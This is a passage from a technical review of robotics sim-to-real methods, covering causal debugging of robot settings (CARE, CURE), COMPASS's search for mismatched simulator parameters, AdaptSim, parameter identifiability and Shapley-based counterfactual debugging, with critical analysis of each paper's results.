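- Two variables that look independent in the data have no arrow between them. The alternative, that two effects exist and happen to cancel, must not occur. Statisticians call this assumption faithfulness.
- The graph has no loops. This is doubtful for measures that cover a whole mission, since a recovery manoeuvre can lead to a new plan and a new plan to another recovery manoeuvre.
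- Hidden common causes are simple enough for the entropy rule to recognise.
- The links that the user ruled out really don't exist.

If engineers had chosen the settings by habit, the settings' estimated effects would also depend on these assumptions. Double machine learning is another way to estimate effects from such a log.

### Checking the ranking on two robots

To check the ranking, Hossen and colleagues took two settings from each of the paths ranked first, third and fourth. They skipped the second because its score was too close to its neighbours'. For each pair, they ran 50 trials on both the simulated Husky and a physical one, varying only those two settings. If the ranking is right, the top pair should make the results vary most.

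| Variance over 50 trials | Rank 1 | Rank 3 | Rank 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Energy, simulated Husky | 24.32 | 13.78 | 7.27 |
| Energy, physical Husky | 64.43 | 26.57 | 12.43 |
| Mission success, simulated Husky | 11.77 | 11.22 | 8.01 |
| Mission success, physical Husky | 2.46 | 2.17 | 1.60 |

The order is as expected in every row and for all the intermediate measures. The differences in energy are large. The gap in mission success between ranks 1 and 3 is small enough to be chance, since with 50 trials per group, one variance can easily be 50% larger than another when there is no real difference.

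The trials also favoured the top pair because they varied those settings over wider ranges than the 400 training runs did. The obstacle-avoidance weight ranged from 0.01 to 0.05 in the training runs and up to 2 in the rank 1 energy trials. The weight on heading for the goal ranged from 0.5 to 1.5 in the training runs and up to 4 in those trials. A setting that moves over a wider range usually produces more variance, whatever its rank. One of the rank 3 settings, the delay that the robot tolerates in its position data, kept its original range.

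The researchers then tested whether the method finds the causes of particular faults. They measured 400 runs on each of two robots, the simulated Husky and the much smaller physical Turtlebot 3. From these they compiled 20 faults, ten failed missions and ten runs with extreme energy use, each with two to four causes. On the Husky, CARE's classification of settings as causes or non-causes matched this list 95% of the time (its accuracy). When they reused the Husky's graph for the Turtlebot, accuracy was 8% lower, precision (the share of identified causes that were real) 4% lower and recall (the share of real causes that were identified) 6% lower. The error shrank as they added runs from the Turtlebot.

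Hossen and colleagues compared CARE with Cooperative Bug Isolation, which looks for settings that correlate with failure. Over both robots, Cooperative Bug Isolation flagged 116 wrong causes and CARE flagged 13. They attribute the difference to causal reasoning, and give the misleading correlation between planner failures and success as an example. But planner failures are an intermediate measure rather than a setting. The settings varied at random, so their correlations with failure were not confounded, and Cooperative Bug Isolation's false alarms may have come from noise in a small number of failed runs.

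### Dropping settings before a search on the real robot

CURE, by the same group, uses the ranking to save trials on real hardware. The researchers first showed that settings that minimised a simulated Turtlebot's energy use made the physical one use 2.57 times as much as it needed to. CURE therefore transfers only the knowledge of which settings matter from simulation, and searches for their best values on the target robot.

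It learns a graph in the same way as CARE, from 1,000 simulated Husky missions, and estimates the effect of each setting $X_i$ on an outcome $y$ relative to the setting's default value $a$:

$$\text{ACE}(X_i) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} \Big(E[y \mid do(X_i = x_j)] - E[y \mid do(X_i = a)]\Big).$$

The formula can understate a strong effect if the default lies in the middle of the range. Suppose a robot uses 4, 6 and 8 units of energy at a setting's three values, with the middle value as the default. The differences from the default are −2, 0 and +2, which average to zero. All of CURE's published effects are zero or positive, so the software may average the absolute differences, which would avoid the problem. The formula doesn't include that step.

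From 34 settings, the researchers kept the five with the largest effects on each of four measures (energy, position error, task completion and safety). Because the lists overlap, ten settings remained. The speed at which the robot starts to treat itself as wider had the largest effect on energy, at 199, followed by the minimum forward speed, at 115. The next largest effect was 25. The turning speed below which the robot counts as stopped had no measurable effect on energy.

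Hossen and colleagues describe this step as removing settings that have no causal effect, but it also removed the forward acceleration limit, which had an effect of 12.6 on energy. The length of time that the planner simulates ahead had an effect of 15.6 and was kept. The number of settings kept is a compromise, because in the researchers' tests a search over few settings improved quickly and then stalled, while a search over more settings was slower but could end up with a better result.

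The second phase is Bayesian optimisation on the target robot. It fits a statistical model to the results so far, estimates how uncertain that model is about untried combinations, and uses both to choose the next combination. The aim was to reduce both energy use and position error. The researchers compared CURE with the same search over all the settings, giving each method 200 tries. In the table, hypervolume measures how much of the range of possible results the best combinations improve on, and efficiency is the rate at which tries completed the task.

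| Where CURE learned the graph | Where it searched | Hypervolume, relative to searching all settings | Efficiency, relative to searching all settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated Husky | Simulated Husky | Higher | 1.3 times |
| Simulated Turtlebot 3 | Physical Turtlebot 3 | 1.5 times | 2.2 times |
| Simulated Husky | Physical Turtlebot 3 | 2 times | 4.6 times |

On the simulated Husky, the full search found combinations of settings about as good as CURE's, but it used more of its budget to find them.

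Another baseline, RidgeCV-MOBO, also cut the list before searching, but it kept the settings with the largest coefficients in a linear regression. It missed the pair that CURE ranked highest. In the hardest transfer, CURE had 48% fewer safety violations and 28% fewer failed tasks than this baseline. This comparison is fairer than the one with the full search, but it doesn't isolate the value of the causal graph. The settings were random in these runs too, so the regression was not confounded. It probably did worse mainly because it can capture only linear effects. A flexible model without a causal graph might have found the same settings, but Hossen and colleagues did not test one.

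The two rankings also disagree. In CARE, the obstacle-avoidance weight and the goal weight formed the top pair for energy. In CURE's list of 34 settings for the same robot, they rank 24th and 19th. CURE used a different version of the local planner, different setting ranges and a different simulated environment, so both lists may be correct. A ranking applies to one set of software, ranges and conditions, and an engineer who changes any of these should compute it again.

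### Stacking cubes in simulation and in reality

An effect estimated in simulation is useful only if the real robot responds similarly. In *Why did I fail?*, Diehl and Ramirez-Amaro (2022) compared simulation with the real robot directly. They wanted a robot to explain its own failures, and their first task was stacking one cube on another.

They simulated 20,000 attempts, each with a random drop height, random sideways and forward offsets between the cubes, and a random colour for each cube. A graph-learning algorithm called Grow-Shrink produced a graph with arrows to success from the height and both offsets. It correctly gave no arrow from either colour, which is a nuisance factor like the shine on the delivery robot's floor. However, the robot followed a fixed procedure, so it had no learned policy that could have come to rely on colour.

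The researchers then estimated the probability of success for each combination of height and offsets, and measured it on two real robots: TIAGo, a wheeled robot with an arm, and UR3, an industrial arm with a suction gripper. They chose 36 combinations and tried each five times, for a total of 180 trials per robot. Their "sim2real accuracy" is a normalised difference between the predicted and measured probabilities over these points, expressed so that higher is better. It was 71% for TIAGo and 69% for UR3.

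If the 71% score is one minus the average gap, as the definition suggests, the predicted and measured probabilities differed by about 29 percentage points on average. It is not the share of outcomes the model predicted correctly. Some of the gap is unavoidable, because five trials measure a probability only roughly. If the true chance of success at a point is one half, even a perfect model would miss the measured share by 19 points on average. The rest was systematic, with the simulation still predicting success at drop heights of about 2 to 3.5 cm, where real cubes began to fall off. The two robots agreed with each other more closely (85%) than either did with the model.

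In a second task, dropping a ball into a plate, bowl or glass, the score was 72%. The algorithm found four links between the container's type, height, size and curvature but could not determine their directions, so the researchers set them by hand. They say this is a common problem.

To explain a failure, the method searches for the smallest change that would have made success likely. For a cube dropped from 5 cm with an offset of 1.5 cm, the predicted chance of success was 58%. Moving to the next lower range of heights raised it to 91%, so the robot explained that the cube "was stacked too high". Reducing the offset would also have worked, so the explanation depended on the order of the search. *Can Causal Models Enhance Robot Navigation?* (Liang, Mitrevski and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from the same group, reused a causal model from simulation on a real TIAGo robot without retraining.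 The model improved navigation around corners and obstacles but helped little on easy routes.

### Keeping the graph and updating the numbers

The cube experiments kept everything the model had learned in simulation. Castri, Beraldo and Bellotto (2026), in *A Practical Causal Framework for Autonomous Mobile Robots*, keep the arrows of the causal graph but replace the probabilities. They assume that the same causal relationships hold in the simulator and in a real building, but with different probabilities.

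They recorded their TIAGo robot moving among people in simulation, for an hour in each of two conference scenes, a poster session and a buffet. The learned graph has three external variables (the time, the place and the presence of obstacles) and three others (the density of people, the robot's speed and its battery use). Time and place influence density. Density and obstacles slow the robot, and its speed affects battery use.

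On the real robot, the researchers recorded two minutes of each scene, with 20 volunteers who queued at posters and gathered around food stations. They then recomputed every probability in the model by counting how often each value occurred given its causes. They estimate that relearning the graph from real data would have required about two hours of recording, so reusing the existing graph saved 98.4% of the recording time. However, the new probabilities reflect only the conditions that occurred during these short recordings.

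The framework also separates forcing a speed from merely observing it. If $L$ is the battery use, $S$ the speed and $O$ the presence of an obstacle, the observed relationship is

$$P(L \mid S) = \sum_O P(L \mid S, O)\,P(O \mid S),$$

while the effect of choosing a speed is

$$P(L \mid do(S)) = \sum_O P(L \mid S, O)\,P(O).$$

In an invented example, 30% of trips meet an obstacle, and a trip at full speed uses 2 units of charge without an obstacle and 4 with one. Obstacles slow the robot down, so perhaps only 5% of the trips recorded at full speed had one. The recorded average at full speed is therefore 2.1 units, but a robot set to full speed on a random trip would use 2.6 on average. In simulated tests with obstacles on 10% to 50% of trips, the formula that gives 2.6 predicted battery use more accurately every time.

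The robot used the model to plan routes that avoid places where the model predicts a crowd. In the real-world tests, a planner that took the shortest path reached 3 of its 9 waypoints in the corridor and 2 of 6 in the food area before aborting. The causal planner took longer detours and reached all 10 of its waypoints in the corridor and all 9 in the food area. Castri and colleagues leave repeated real trials to future work. The shortest-path planner did not account for crowds, so the result shows that predicting crowds helps, but not that the prediction has to come from a causal graph. In simulation, with 200 trials per method, the causal planner also beat a planner that keeps its distance from people.

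They say that keeping the diagram's arrows would fail if the model omits a physical influence, such as battery temperature, or if people change how they behave, for example by deliberately blocking the robot. Recounting would not correct the model in either case, because the counts would go into a diagram with the wrong causes.

### When the graph is wrong

Learned graphs are often unstable. *Shaky Structures* (Hulse, Eisty and Menzies, 2025) applied four graph-learning algorithms, including the FCI that CARE and CURE use, to 23 software datasets. In 100 comparisons, two algorithms given the same data typically agreed on a quarter of the arrows that either had found. Removing 10% of the data could change the graph a great deal. Lines of code appeared to cause bugs in one version of a program, but the reverse appeared true in another. None of the data came from robots, but two of the datasets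 recorded software performance under different settings, which is close to what CARE records.

*Shaky Structures* compares graphs with each other, so it cannot show which one is right. In *The Causal Chambers*, Gamella, Peters and Bühlmann (2024) built two small machines, a wind tunnel and a light tunnel, whose causal relationships they knew from physics and checked with randomised experiments. In the light tunnel, two algorithms found the strong linear effects but had trouble with nonlinear and weak ones. On time series from the wind tunnel, PCMCI+ did about as well as random guessing. Castri and colleagues used a related algorithm. Their graph, which has only six variables, matched what they expected, which is reassuring but not an independent check. *Anomaly Detection and Root Cause Analysis for Microservice Systems* (2026) reports that all the common algorithms it tested had difficulty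 with large graphs and with the direction of arrows.

If the causal graph is missing an arrow from a setting, CURE estimates that setting's effect as zero and drops it. The later search never varies the setting, so results on the real robot can't reveal the mistake. If an arrow between two intermediate measures points the wrong way, CURE misses the effect along that path or attributes it to the wrong setting. If a common cause is missing, the estimate can have the wrong sign, as it did for planner failures.

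The shiny floor shows how an arrow can go missing from the causal graph. When two in nine floors are slippery and the finish is random, shine's gains on slippery floors and its losses on grippy ones cancel. CURE tests for linear correlation, which is zero here, so the algorithm would remove the link between shine and return. The faithfulness assumption excludes this coincidence.

An engineer can test most of the graph by forcing settings in the simulator. CURE's 1,000 random runs are already enough to test the settings' total effects. Each run has a value for every setting, so the engineer can split the same runs into high and low values of each setting in turn. With 500 runs on each side and a correction for 34 comparisons, a difference in mean energy of more than about a fifth of energy's standard deviation would be statistically significant. If a setting shows such a difference but has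 no path to energy in the graph, the graph is missing an arrow.

Testing the intermediate arrows requires new runs in which the program changes the measure itself. To find out whether planner failures reduce mission success, for example, it could make the planner fail at random moments and compare the success rates. CARE's 50-trial checks were a step in this direction, but they covered only highly ranked paths. A check should also include some settings from the bottom of the list, because a wrongly removed arrow would put a setting there.

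These experiments can confirm the graph only for the simulator. When Hossen and colleagues compared the graphs of the Husky and the Turtlebot, most arrows matched, but each graph had some that the other lacked. They recommend looking for the missing arrows with a few runs on the target robot.

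## COMPASS, a search for the simulator parameters behind the sim-to-real gap

*What Went Wrong?* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) presents COMPASS, a method for finding which simulator parameters, such as friction, damping and sensor offsets, make simulated runs differ from real ones, and for correcting them. COMPASS uses real runs from the first round, whereas CURE learned its ranking in simulation and used the target robot only for the final search. Engineers usually pick a handful of parameters to tune by hand, but the robot simulator robosuite exposes more than 400, and the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of parameters.

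The outcome that COMPASS studies is a distance between two trajectories. Suppose the state has *K* parts, such as the positions of two pucks. For part *k*, the trajectory gap is

$$d_k(\tau_{\text{sim}}, \tau_{\text{real}}) = \sum_{t=0}^{T} \lVert s_{k,t,\text{sim}} - s_{k,t,\text{real}} \rVert_2,$$

the distance between the simulated and the real position at each time step, added up over the run.

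### One round of the loop

1. Train a policy in the simulator with the current parameter values $\epsilon_i$.
2. Run the policy *N* times in the simulator and *N* times on the real system. Stop if the average gap between the paired runs is at or below a threshold ζ.
3. For each real run, draw *M* new sets of parameter values near $\epsilon_i$, run the policy in a simulator with each set, and record the gap to that real run.
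4. Fit a neural network that predicts the gap from the parameters and the actions, and that also learns which parameters it needs.
5. Change the parameters in the direction that lowers the predicted gap, and go back to step 1 with the new values $\epsilon_{i+1}$.

The network in step 4, $f_\phi(\epsilon, a; \mathcal{G})$, contains a causal graph $\mathcal{G}$, a table of zeros and ones with a row for each parameter and a column for each part of the state. The network encodes every parameter separately, and a zero in the table blocks that parameter's path to that part's gap. Training adjusts a probability $\psi_{ij}$ for each link and draws the table from those probabilities, using a smooth approximation to a coin toss so that gradients can reach them. All the probabilities start at 1. Training minimises

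$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} \lVert f_\phi(\epsilon^m, a^m; \mathcal{G}_\psi) - d^m \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert \psi \rVert_p^p.$$

The first term is the prediction error. The second penalizes every link, adding λ for a link with a probability of 1. A link therefore remains only if removing it would raise the squared error by more than λ, which was 0.003 in the air-hockey experiments.

In the next round, COMPASS randomises only the parameters whose largest link probability exceeds a threshold. It draws each one uniformly from a range around its current value and leaves the rest fixed.

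Since the program draws each parameter independently, step 3 is a randomised experiment, like the coin toss for the floor's finish. COMPASS doesn't need CARE's assumptions about hidden common causes, because its graph has no intermediate measures. The graph shows which parameters influence the gap, but not which ones have the wrong values. For example, if the simulated friction is already right, changing it still widens the gap, so the graph should include it. To find the parameters that were wrong, an engineer has to look at how far step 5 moved each value.

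An exclusion is also hard to reverse. Once COMPASS holds a parameter fixed, later data contain no evidence of its influence, and the penalty works against restoring the link. But the policy changes every round, and a retrained policy may reach states where an excluded parameter has a large effect.

### Why the gradient goes through the network

Step 5 averages the predicted gaps over the *K* parts and moves the parameters downhill:

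$$J = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} f_{\phi,k}(\epsilon, a; \mathcal{G}_\psi), \qquad \epsilon \leftarrow \epsilon - \eta\, \nabla_\epsilon J.$$

The network is a chain of smooth operations, so standard software computes this gradient exactly. An ordinary physics simulator returns only a trajectory, with no derivative. One could estimate the derivative by changing each parameter slightly in turn, but with 64 parameters each downhill step would take 65 runs. Collisions also make the estimate unreliable, since a puck that just clips an obstacle ends up far from one that just misses it. Differentiable simulators exist, but Shin, Anilkumar and colleagues (2026), in *Informationally Decoupled Trajectory Design for Sim-to-Real System Identification*, note that the smoothed contact models in these simulators limit their use in tasks with many contacts.

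COMPASS does one batch of simulator runs per round and can then take any number of descent steps without running the simulator again. Those steps follow the network's approximation, which is reliable only near the sampled values, so the next round starts with fresh samples.

### Air hockey with 64 parameters

In the main experiment, a robot arm strikes a puck into a second puck, which must bounce off a wall and get around an obstacle to reach a goal. The policy chooses only the pusher's starting position, angle and speed. Small errors grow with each collision, and the fan that floats the pucks blows unevenly.

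Huang and colleagues first used one simulator to stand in for reality, so that they knew the true parameter values. They changed 13 of the 64 parameters: the pusher's speed loss, the sliding friction of both pucks, two camera offsets, and the damping of the pusher, both pucks, all four walls and the obstacle. Within two rounds the graph was very sparse. It linked nine of the 13 to the pucks' paths and missed the damping of three walls and the obstacle. From their starting positions, the pucks hardly ever hit those walls, and their rare contacts with the front wall or the obstacle were slow. The graph was therefore accurate for these shots, but a policy that learned to bounce the puck off the left wall would need a parameter that COMPASS had dropped.

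Each of the ten rounds used 10 runs in the target simulator and 640 in the one being tuned. The researchers compared COMPASS with three other methods:

- NPDR learns a probability distribution over parameter values from simulated samples.
- EXI-Net learns a model of the dynamics that takes the parameters as inputs, and searches for the parameters by gradient.
- Tune-Net predicts the difference in parameters directly from a pair of trajectories.

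For the eight parameters whose recovery the researchers plot, the final error averaged 22% for COMPASS, 29% for NPDR, 95% for EXI-Net and 385% for Tune-Net. COMPASS also ended with the smallest trajectory gap. All eight parameters started with wrong values, so this test doesn't show whether COMPASS leaves an influential parameter unchanged when its value is already correct.

The researchers then trained policies for a real table, with the fan at two speeds. Each row of the results covers five policies, with ten shots per policy.

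| Fan | Where the policy trained | Mean trajectory gap | Final distance to goal centre | Success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Original simulator | 7.60 | 0.35 | 0% |
| Low | Tuned by NPDR | 5.18 | 0.18 | 39% |
| Low | Tuned by COMPASS | 4.02 | 0.12 | 80% |
| High | Original simulator | 6.07 | 0.29 | 20% |
| High | Tuned by NPDR | 5.63 | 0.15 | 47% |
| High | Tuned by COMPASS | 3.97 | 0.13 | 75% |

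COMPASS did best at both speeds. The success rates of NPDR's five policies varied so much (a standard deviation of 33 points at low speed and 41 at high) that some of them probably did well.

The methods ranked in the same order in two smaller experiments. In one, a real ball had to bounce off two plates into a basket. COMPASS cut 82 parameters to four (the ball's mass and damping, and the damping of each plate). The resulting policies succeeded in 86% of trials, against 58% with NPDR and 30% with the original simulator. In the other, a simulated arm pushed a long block to a target position in a second simulator. COMPASS kept three of 67 parameters, and the success rate was 70%, against 50% with EXI-Net, 40% with NPDR and 10% without tuning.

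Neither air-hockey test ran the whole loop, because the simulated one used a scripted policy and the real one reused a fixed set of real trajectories instead of collecting new ones with each retrained policy. The tests also don't isolate the graph's contribution. Huang and colleagues show that a larger λ makes the graph sparser, but they don't report how well a policy performs without the sparsity penalty.

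### A gap in the trajectory is not a gap in return

Huang and colleagues observe that policies did better on the real table when the simulated and real trajectories matched more closely. They also cite a theorem that gives only an upper bound on how much return a policy can lose when the dynamics change by a given amount, so a large mismatch may not reduce return at all.

Suppose the simulated delivery robot drives 10 cm further to the left than the real one throughout a 100-step trip down a wide corridor. The trajectory gap adds up to 10 metres, but the robot still docks. Suppose also that the simulator gets the floor's friction slightly wrong, so that the real robot ends its last step 5 cm further on than the simulated one and misses the dock. This adds at most 0.05 metres to the gap, but the return falls from 9 to 2. Removing the link from friction would raise the squared error by at most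 0.0025, which is less than the 0.003 penalty for keeping the link. With that penalty, COMPASS would correct the steering and drop the friction.

This is unlikely to happen in the paper's tasks. The air-hockey reward depends on where the second puck ends up, and nearly everything that changes either puck's path before then also changes that end point. The same is true of a ball that has to bounce twice into a basket. However, at the high fan speed, the success rate did not rise in proportion to the reduction in the gap. NPDR cut the gap by 0.44 and raised success by 27 points, while COMPASS cut the gap by a further 1.66 and raised success by another 28 points.

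The experiments don't test confused policies either. Six of the 64 air-hockey parameters describe the lighting, but the policy receives the pucks' positions as numbers, so it could not have learned to follow a reflection. In principle, COMPASS could expose the confusion in a policy like the delivery robot's, because step 3 runs the policy again in each altered simulator, and a different finish would change how the robot brakes and therefore its path.

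In *AdaptSim*, Ren, Dai and colleagues (2023) directly tested which outcome to use when choosing simulator settings. They compared their method with BayesSim, which infers the settings that best reproduce the target's trajectories. AdaptSim instead looks for the settings that produce the best policy for the target, whether or not the trajectories match. In simulation, a second policy first learns to adjust the settings after seeing how the task policy behaved in many invented target worlds. It then makes the same kind of adjustment after a few real runs.

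One task was to swing up a double pendulum. In four tests, the target had some parameter values outside the simulator's allowed range, so no setting could match it exactly. In the table, a reward of 0 is what wide randomisation achieves, and 1 is the best that any allowed setting could give.

| Target | Trajectory gap, BayesSim | Trajectory gap, AdaptSim | Reward, BayesSim | Reward, AdaptSim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
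| 1 | 12.1 | 17.6 | 0.76 | 0.96 |
| 2 | 11.1 | 21.7 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 16.4 | 39.9 | 0.23 | 0.95 |
| 4 | 56.4 | 75.8 | 0.96 | 0.98 |

BayesSim had the smaller trajectory gap but the lower reward on every target. On the third, its gap was less than half the other method's, but its simulator produced a policy with a quarter of the reward.

An experiment in which a real robot scooped up thin, rigid slices of imitation cucumber with a spatula gave a similar result. AdaptSim selected a simulator with ellipsoidal slices, and the resulting policy succeeded in 60% of trials. BayesSim selected cylinders, which look much more like cucumber slices, but the resulting policy failed completely. When the target lay inside the simulator's range, however, matching trajectories worked about as well as AdaptSim in the pushing task (0.98 against 0.95). Matching trajectories is therefore a reasonable goal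 when the simulator can represent the real system, but a poor one when it can't and the engineer has to choose which errors to keep.

Much of the field assumes that the loss in performance will shrink as the simulator's parameters approach the real ones. *Dynamics as Prompts* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), which shares five of its seven authors with COMPASS, states this assumption explicitly. It is a safe assumption in that paper's tests, which use one parameter for scooping and five for air hockey, all chosen because they matter to the task. COMPASS is meant for cases in which nobody has already picked out the parameters that matter.

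Neither COMPASS nor AdaptSim shows when in an episode the return was lost, which takes a different method, counterfactual debugging.

### Wrong parameters that fit the data

Simulator parameters can be wrong even when the trajectory gap is small and the simulator could match reality perfectly. Shin and colleagues show this with a system whose state changes by θ*u* − φ*v* in each step, where *u* is the push, *v* is the velocity, and θ and φ are the unknown response and damping.

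Suppose every recorded step has *u* = 1 and *v* = 1. The pairs (0.5, 0.2) and (0.6, 0.3) then both predict a change of 0.3, and no amount of such data can distinguish them. If half the steps instead push from rest (*u* = 1, *v* = 0) and half coast (*u* = 0, *v* = 1), the first half reveals θ and the second half φ. The share of the information about θ that remains once φ is also unknown is

$$1 - \frac{\left(\sum_t u_t v_t\right)^2}{\sum_t u_t^2 \sum_t v_t^2},$$

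which is 0 for the steady push and 1 for the alternating one. In their experiment, both kinds of recording led to an almost perfect fit. The parameters from the steady push were badly wrong, and they predicted new trajectories much less well.

Huang and colleagues acknowledge that coupled parameters can trap COMPASS in a local minimum, but argue that this matters little if the sim-to-real gap is small. That holds as long as the policy behaves as it did in the recordings, but retraining is supposed to change its behaviour. When two parameters have the same effect, the sparsity penalty also favours keeping one of them, which is then adjusted to compensate for the other's error, so an engineer who reads the result as a diagnosis would blame the wrong parameter.

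Shin and colleagues address this by designing the motion before recording it. They divide a 10-second run into five segments and search for commands that separate each parameter from all the others in at least one segment. They tested the method on simulated targets, whose true parameters were known. On Go2, a four-legged robot with 50 unknown parameters, the average error was 7.3% of the search range, compared with 10.3% for an earlier method that minimises total uncertainty. On G1, a humanoid with 68 unknown parameters, the errors were 1.3% and 3.7%. On a small drone with 17 parameters, a simpler criterion did better, with an error of 1.6% compared with 2.1% for their method.

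Shin and colleagues also retrained Go2's walking policy with the estimated parameters. The policy fell in 0.7% of trials on the target, compared with 1.8% for the earlier method and 22% for a policy trained with the original parameters. Results were weaker on a real humanoid, the Booster K1. Prediction error on new recordings fell by 14.4%, compared with 11.9% when the robot had only repeated standard movements, and they say that control improved only a little. They suggest that the robot's own sensors may reveal too few of its parameters.

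*Learning What Matters* (2026) describes QOED, a method that tries to identify only the critical parameters and discounts information that could equally come from the others. Its average error in Shin and colleagues' Go2 test was 37%, but that average includes parameters QOED did not try to identify, so it is a poor measure of how well the method serves a particular task.

### Trajectories that drift apart, and errors that no parameter can fix

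COMPASS compares positions at each time step, which suits an air-hockey shot that lasts two and a half seconds. Dao and Fern (2026), in *Simulator Adaptation for Sim-to-Real Learning of Legged Locomotion via Proprioceptive Distribution Matching*, explain that this works poorly for walking robots because a slightly different first step soon leads to a completely different trajectory, even if the simulator is nearly right.

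The method compares the simulated and real measurements as collections of values, ignoring their order. Suppose a knee angle alternates between 0° and 30° in the simulator, and the real knee does the same one step later. A step-by-step comparison gives an error of 30° at every step, but after sorting, the two lists are identical and the distance is zero. Dao and Fern apply this to joint positions, joint velocities and the policy's actions, so they need no cameras to track the robot's body. In simulated tests on Go2, the method recovered parameters about as well as methods that had access to the full state. On hardware, less than five minutes of data was enough to reduce a robot's drift substantially, including when it walked on two legs.

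Their best policy came from a small network that adds a correction to each joint's torque. This correction can cover effects that the simulator leaves out, which adjusting parameters can't. As *Physical AI* (2026) puts it, no parameter value "repairs a model that omits cable twisting". *Effective Parameters, Real Behavior* (2026), however, argues that a few parameters can often absorb the missing effects if engineers accept values that differ from the measured ones, as with the ellipsoidal cucumber. But values chosen this way no longer describe the physical system, so they are of little use for working out what was wrong with the simulator.

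Yu and Liu (2026), in *Neural Fidelity Calibration for Informative Sim-to-Real Adaptation*, estimate both kinds of error together. They write the next state as

$$s_{t+1} = f_\psi(s_t, a_t \mid e) + g_\phi(s_t, a_t \mid e) + \text{noise},$$

where $f_\psi$ is the simulator with its parameters, $g_\phi$ is whatever remains after calibration, and $e$ is the terrain, which the method also corrects for sensing errors. They deployed a wheeled Jackal robot with a broken front axle on snow, mud and wet grass. The method inferred almost no damping in the broken wheel, as one would expect of a wheel that spins freely.

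On this terrain the robot completed 26% of its laps when it retrained on its own recordings alone, 52% when it also calibrated the parameters, and 70% with the remainder included. Each figure comes from 27 laps, so the last improvement, from 14 laps to 19, could be chance. In simulation the remainder improved the return in all ten combinations of robot and terrain, with gains that ranged from slight to large. Yu and Liu warn that a short run may not determine the parameters and the remainder uniquely, and say the inferred values should be read together with the policy's results.

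### Dividing a budget of real runs

Every method here needs time on the real robot, unlike the main alternative, domain randomisation over fixed ranges. Rizvi and Tomar (2026), in *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?*, measured the trade-off on a simulated pendulum. The assumed mass and length were both 1.0, while the hidden "real" values were 2.0 and 1.5. They varied the number of real runs used to measure these values from 0 to 50, and the width of the randomisation around the estimate from none to 50% on either side. They trained ten policies for each combination.

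With no real runs and no randomisation, the mean return was −771 (higher is better). Five real runs raised it to about −420 and ten to −344, while fifty added almost nothing more (−337). Once there was any real data, randomising around the estimate never helped, and the widest range lowered the return by 165 to 198 points. Randomising over every plausible mass and length, without measuring them, gave −749. That range included the true values, but a single policy that has to handle every possible pendulum is mediocre on each of them.

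The parameter estimates stayed poor because the sensors were noisy. Their average distance from the true values was 1.12 before any measurement and still 0.64 after 50 runs. So most of the gain in return came without accurate parameters, which fits the AdaptSim results.

Rizvi and Tomar interpret their findings narrowly. The training simulator used the same equations as the target, with only two unknowns, so measuring them could hardly fail. They expect randomisation to help more when the simulator omits something. Even in their setting, randomisation helped significantly when the developers had no real runs and the pendulum was much further from what they had assumed.

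The developers could also use real runs to train the policy directly. In Ren and colleagues' experiments on pushing a heavy bottle to a target, AdaptSim reached a reward of about 0.83 with 16 real pushes, while training only on the real robot took 40. Direct training works better on simpler tasks. It achieved very little on the scooping task, which needs a more complicated movement.

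## Counterfactual debugging, which traces lost return to single time steps

COMPASS finds the simulator parameters that make simulated runs drift from real ones, but not the time steps at which the drift lowers the policy's return. *Counterfactual Debugging the World Model Transfer Gap* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that looks for those steps. It starts from a single episode in which a policy did worse in the real environment than it had in a world model. A world model here is any program that predicts what the environment will do next, whether engineers wrote it or a neural network learned it. The model and the real environment may have differed at hundreds of steps in that episode, and the method looks for the few that caused the lost return.

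### Measuring the gap in return

The world model transfer gap is the return from one recorded real episode minus the policy's mean return in the world model:

$$\Delta = Y_{\text{real}} - E_{\text{model}}[Y].$$

In one of the paper's examples, an agent scores 21 at Pong in the world model and 15 in the "real" game, so the gap is −6. Because $Y_{\text{real}}$ comes from a single episode, the gap includes any luck in that episode.

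Unlike COMPASS's trajectory gap, this gap ignores any mismatch that leaves the return unchanged. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) shows how much that can matter by comparing two models of a small puzzle in which an agent must fetch a key and open a door. The models' total prediction errors differed by only 1%, but a planner reached the goal in 97% of episodes with one model and 37% with the other. The better model made errors only on irrelevant details, such as a wandering distractor, while the worse model also misplaced the agent and the key.

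### Giving each step a switch

Li and colleagues give every time step a switch. When the switch is on, the world model determines the next state and the reward; otherwise, the step happens as it did in reality. They replay the episode with some switches on and see how the return changes.

Suppose the delivery robot makes a three-step trip on a slippery floor. The world model predicts a return of 9, but the real robot earns 2. Reality differs from the model at every step. At step 1, there is a poster on the wall. At step 2, the floor looks matt instead of shiny, so the robot doesn't brake early. At step 3, the wheels slip more than the model predicts. These are invented returns for each combination of switches:

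| Steps that follow the world model | Return |
|---|---|
| None, or only step 1 | 2 |
| Step 2, with or without step 1 | 3 |
| Step 3, with or without step 1 | 2 |
| Steps 2 and 3, with or without step 1 | 9 |

If only step 2 follows the model, the robot brakes early and stops slightly closer to the dock, but still slides past it. If only step 3 follows the model, the robot brakes too late for the better grip to help. Testing one step at a time would therefore explain only 1 of the 7 lost points and show nothing wrong at step 3.

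The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among the players, avoids this. Computing it means turning on the switches one at a time in every possible order, recording how much each one raises the return, and averaging its gains over the orders. Step 2 adds 1 point if it is switched on before step 3 and 7 points if it is switched on after, so its value is 4. Step 3 adds 0 points if it is switched on before step 2 and 6 points if it is switched on after, so its value is 3. The poster always adds 0. The three values add up to the 7 lost points.

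For an episode of *T* steps, the general formula is

$$\phi_t = \sum_{Z \,\subseteq\, \{1,\dots,T\}\setminus\{t\}} \frac{|Z|!\,(T-|Z|-1)!}{T!}\,\big[f(Z\cup\{t\}) - f(Z)\big], \qquad f(Z) = Y_{\text{real}} - Y_Z.$$

Here $Y_Z$ is the return when the steps in the set *Z* follow the model. The fraction is the share of orders in which exactly those steps come before step *t*. Since *f* subtracts the new return from the real one, the robot's credits are −4 and −3, which add up to the gap of −7.

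Single-step tests can also assign too much blame. Shah (2026), in *Causal Agent Replay*, studies language-model agents that fail only when two steps are both bad. Correcting either step prevents the failure, so each gets full blame when tested separately. In an artificial case where Shah knew the right answer, the Shapley values were 0.44 and 0.45, close to an equal split of the true total of 0.91.

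### When the replay leaves the recorded path

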